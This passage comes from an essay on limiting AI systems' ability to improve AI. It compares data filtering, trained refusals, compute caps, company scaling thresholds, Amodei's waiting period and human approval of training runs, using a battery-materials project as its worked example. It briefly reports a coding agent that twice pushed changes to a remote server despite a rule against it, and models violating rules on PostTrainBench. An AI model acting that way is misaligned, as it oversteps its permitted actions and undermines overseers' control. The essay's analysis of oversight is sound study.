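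On RE-Bench, for example, such a model might still do well on the kernel task but would probably do badly on the scaling-law task. So filtering would least affect engineering, which AI already does well, and most affect the knowledge needed to choose ideas.

Withholding existing papers and software libraries could still slow the AI down considerably, since most of the speedup on the NanoGPT speedrun came from ideas already in them. The AI would have to rediscover a great deal. It could work out the basics fairly quickly, since training a network is an application of calculus that any good physicist could derive. But much of the rest, such as which optimiser works best, took many years of experiments to find out.

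The filter would also be hard to design. Words like "gradient", "network" and "training" appear in papers on groundwater, epidemics and sports medicine, so a keyword search would flag those too. A second program could pick out the papers that are actually about machine learning, as in the biology experiment, but a materials-science paper that uses a neural network trained on crystal data belongs to both fields. The developer would have to either remove it, and lose part of the scientific literature the AI needs, or keep it, and let the AI learn some machine learning.

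An AI doing research would also keep reading after its training. The filtered models could use information they were shown, so a science AI given a machine-learning textbook could presumably learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could keep sensitive databases separate and open them only to trusted users. A developer could restrict a science AI's library in the same way, but would then have to withhold material from the AI during use as well as leave it out of training. Public textbooks and code are also plentiful for machine learning, unlike for dangerous biology, so anyone who obtained the weights could restore the missing knowledge fairly cheaply.

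*Deep Ignorance* suggests an experiment that could help settle whether filtering works. Researchers could train two small models, one of them on data with machine learning filtered out, and then give both the same practice on Kaggle-style tasks. The models wouldn't have to be large, because a 3-billion-parameter model has already become good at such tasks with practice. If the filtered model caught up quickly, filtering would offer little protection. The restrictions companies announced in 2026 instead limit how and when people use a model.

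The best argument that it is hopeless to leave out AI research ability doesn't depend on the experiment's result. Some frontier science, including the making of AlphaFold, consists of building better AI tools. An AI that couldn't train a neural network or diagnose one that failed couldn't do this work, however much biology it knew. Leaving the ability out, even if it were possible, would therefore make the AI a less useful scientist. This argument is convincing if the AI has to build its own tools, but much less so if people build them and the AI only uses them.

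### A search for better battery materials

A model that has the ability might instead decline to use it for AI research. This is cheaper than retraining from scratch, and the developer can change the rule later or apply it only to some users. But deciding what the model should decline is difficult even in a simple project.

Suppose a laboratory is searching a million candidate crystals for a new solid battery material. If a simulation based on quantum mechanics takes two hours per crystal and the laboratory has 100 machines, simulating them all would take 833 days. These numbers are made up but plausible.

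A science AI suggests a quicker way. It simulates 20,000 of the crystals, which takes about 17 days, and trains a neural network on the results to predict how well a crystal conducts ions. The network ranks the whole million in a few hours. The AI then simulates the best 1,000 to check the predictions, which takes less than a day. The experiments needed to get the network working take 12 days on eight GPUs at first, but the AI cuts this to four days by speeding up a kernel and tuning the optimiser.

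Three possible rules would treat the project very differently:

| Step | No work on the AI's successors | No better training methods | No machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate 20,000 crystals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Train the network | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Speed up the kernel | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tune the optimiser | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
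| Measure the network's errors | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Choose crystals to make | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Total time | 22 days | 30 days | 833 days |

Forbidding only work on the AI's successors wouldn't limit the science, but what the rule forbids would depend entirely on the work's purpose. If the crystal network uses attention, as many networks now do, the faster kernel might also speed up the training of a language model. The optimiser might be useful for that training too, as Muon has been. Once someone at the company copied the code, the AI would have helped to improve its successor without breaking its rule.

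Forbidding better training methods stops that and makes this project only eight days longer. The delay would be much greater in a project that spends most of its time on training. If the experiments took a year instead of 12 days, forgoing the same threefold speedup would add eight months.

Forbidding all machine learning makes the search take more than two years. The science AI could still end up improving AI, because the simulations also multiply matrices, and a faster kernel for them might be useful in AI.

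A more careful rule would forbid only improvements that could help to train a language model. A new kind of optimiser might help, but a better learning rate for this particular network probably couldn't. This rule would hinder the science less, but whoever applies it has to predict which methods will carry over to language models. Expert reviewers have proved poor at a similar task, predicting which research ideas will work.

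Training the AI to decline AI research would also be hard to combine with leaving out knowledge of the field, because the AI would need a good deal of that knowledge to recognise such research. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. This may be because a model has to understand a kind of behaviour to avoid it.

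Models don't always follow clear rules either, as the violations on PostTrainBench showed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that its author's coding agent twice sent changes to a remote server despite a rule in capital letters against it, and concludes that only restrictions built into the software can be relied on. A refusal learned in training may hold up better than these written instructions, but the results for circuit breaking are a reason to doubt how deep such training goes. It also offers no protection against a developer who changes its mind, because the developer can train the refusal away.

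### Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI

Some of these problems come from asking one general agent to do a whole project. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed ways to get the benefits of advanced AI without such an agent.

Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a world of AI services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. Together they could do everything people want from a general AI, but no single system would need lasting goals of its own. In the battery project, one service would run the simulations, another would predict conductivity and a third would plan the synthesis, while people would decide how to combine them. AlphaFold is roughly this kind of service.

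Someone has to build the services, however, and Drexler expected AI to automate much of that work, with services that develop other services. His proposal therefore allows AI to improve AI, and relies for safety on dividing up the process and keeping it under human direction. A developer who wanted to bar self-improvement could leave out the services that develop AI, but people would then have to build every new tool themselves. That might be acceptable for a few important problems, such as protein structure, but across the whole of science it would be a serious handicap that a competitor with one general model wouldn't have.

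*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing what those theories predict. Its answers would be probabilities, so it could express doubt when several theories fit. It would have no goals and carry out no plans.

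A materials scientist might ask the science AI how likely a crystal is to remain stable at room temperature, or which experiment would best distinguish between two explanations of a battery's failure. People would then do the experiment. The AI could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

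A system that doesn't act, such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, is attractive as a science AI because it can't start a training run or copy its own weights. But it could still be very useful for AI research, because someone could ask it which of two training methods is likely to give a better model. Today's agents are good at carrying out experiments but poor at choosing them, and a Scientist AI would supply much of the judgement they lack. Bengio and colleagues see it as a tool for research, including AI safety research. So it would remove the danger of an AI that improves itself on its own initiative, but people could still use it to speed up AI development unless they agreed not to ask certain questions.

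### Limits on computing power

A developer can also let an AI keep the ability to improve AI but restrict what it can access. An AI without access to its own weights, the company's training code or a large cluster of chips can't train its successor, however skilled it is and whether or not it obeys.

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. The slower version of the battery project used eight GPUs for 12 days, or 96 GPU-days. Training a frontier model on 10,000 GPUs for three months would take about 900,000 GPU-days. A limit of 1,000 GPU-days per project would allow the materials scientists about ten times what that version used, while making a frontier training run impossible.

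The limit on computing power would do much less to prevent the AI from finding better training methods. The training runs in the NanoGPT speedrun and in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's alignment study were so short that thousands of them would fit within the limit. People could then test the best methods on a larger scale. So the limit would keep an AI from running the whole loop alone, but the AI could still make a large contribution to it.

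### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

Permission is harder to measure, and so far the AI companies decide for themselves how much to give. Their safety policies set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. "High" requires stronger security, and "Critical" requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google treats the automation of machine-learning research as part of the risk of losing control of its models.

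Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a single threshold that the company can meet in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate. For this to count, much of the increase must plausibly come from automated research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

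Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at twice that rate therefore brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic clarified the definition in April because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean twice as much output per researcher, which is a lower bar.

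On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

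Counting expected progress makes sense, because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it has already been done. But it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, since, as Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. The evidence for past acceleration was already close to the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before.

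Claude can still do AI research once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to attempt ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish reports for outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security against the most capable governments, but Anthropic says it can't commit to these on its own. All of these measures could make AI-assisted research safer, but a developer who wanted to prevent such research would need another rule.

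Barring a science AI from AI research wouldn't make it harmless. The same threshold in the policy also mentions energy, robotics and weapons as fields in which very fast progress could be dangerous. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that would temporarily restrict the use of new frontier models in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Amodei considers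 a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose AI's benefits.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the period may grow and that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

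The waiting period is clearly better for science than the other restrictions because it applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. A new model could start on the battery project at once, including the kernel and the optimiser. The wait also gives people time to find a model's faults before that model influences the next one.

This is the rule that doesn't restrict the battery project, and it has the same weakness. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, while outsiders can't see what it does. A method that speeds up alignment experiments could easily speed up all experiments. Still, a company usually knows why it is doing a piece of research, whereas a single request may not give a model enough information to tell. A boundary based on purpose is therefore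 more workable in a company's own rules than in a model's refusals, provided that someone outside the company can check.

The waiting period may also achieve little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds it to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. For example, if the new AI would make research 20% faster, work that takes 60 days with the old one would take 50 with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays research by only ten days. If the new AI would double the speed, the delay would be 30 days, so the rule has more effect when AI improves in larger jumps.

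Their numbers depend on the forecasting model, which could be wrong about how fast AI research will accelerate, but the reasoning relies little on it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait stopped all progress, six of them would add only 12 weeks.

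In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Such a pause would be a much stronger restriction, but it would also apply to human researchers.

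Commercial pressure discourages longer waiting periods. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as a plan to make AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep any voluntary restriction short. A law that applied to every developer would weaken that reason, which is much of the case for making the waiting period compulsory.

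### Whether it is enough for people to stay in charge

Many people who work on AI would say that none of this requires a less capable model. The KANSI proposal was meant to avoid AI-made changes that people couldn't understand. As long as people choose the goals, study the results and approve each large training run, AI can help with the rest much as a compiler or a search engine does. A company can reasonably require that approval because large runs are few and expensive. Scientists would keep all their tools, and nobody would have to decide whether writing a kernel counts as AI research.

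Anthropic has stated a similar position. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It is also considering policy changes that would keep people in charge of developing these models.

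Human control of this kind limits what an AI can do on its own initiative, but it doesn't do much to limit the speed of progress. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while people were still directing the research.

People also need to understand what they are approving. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that researchers who do less of the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, just as AI gives them more to check. Anthropic shows signs of this pressure. Infobae reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45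 hours. A few heavy users may raise the average a lot, and much of the code may not need careful reading. But Anthropic has warned investors that it may lose sight of some processes as Claude does more of the work.

AI can help with the checking, and Anthropic plans to use it for that. People would then depend on one AI's account of another's work, which is safer if the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track what their AI systems have permission to do, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how researchers spend their time. With those records, companies would have some warning if people were still approving the training runs but no longer had the time or knowledge to reject one.
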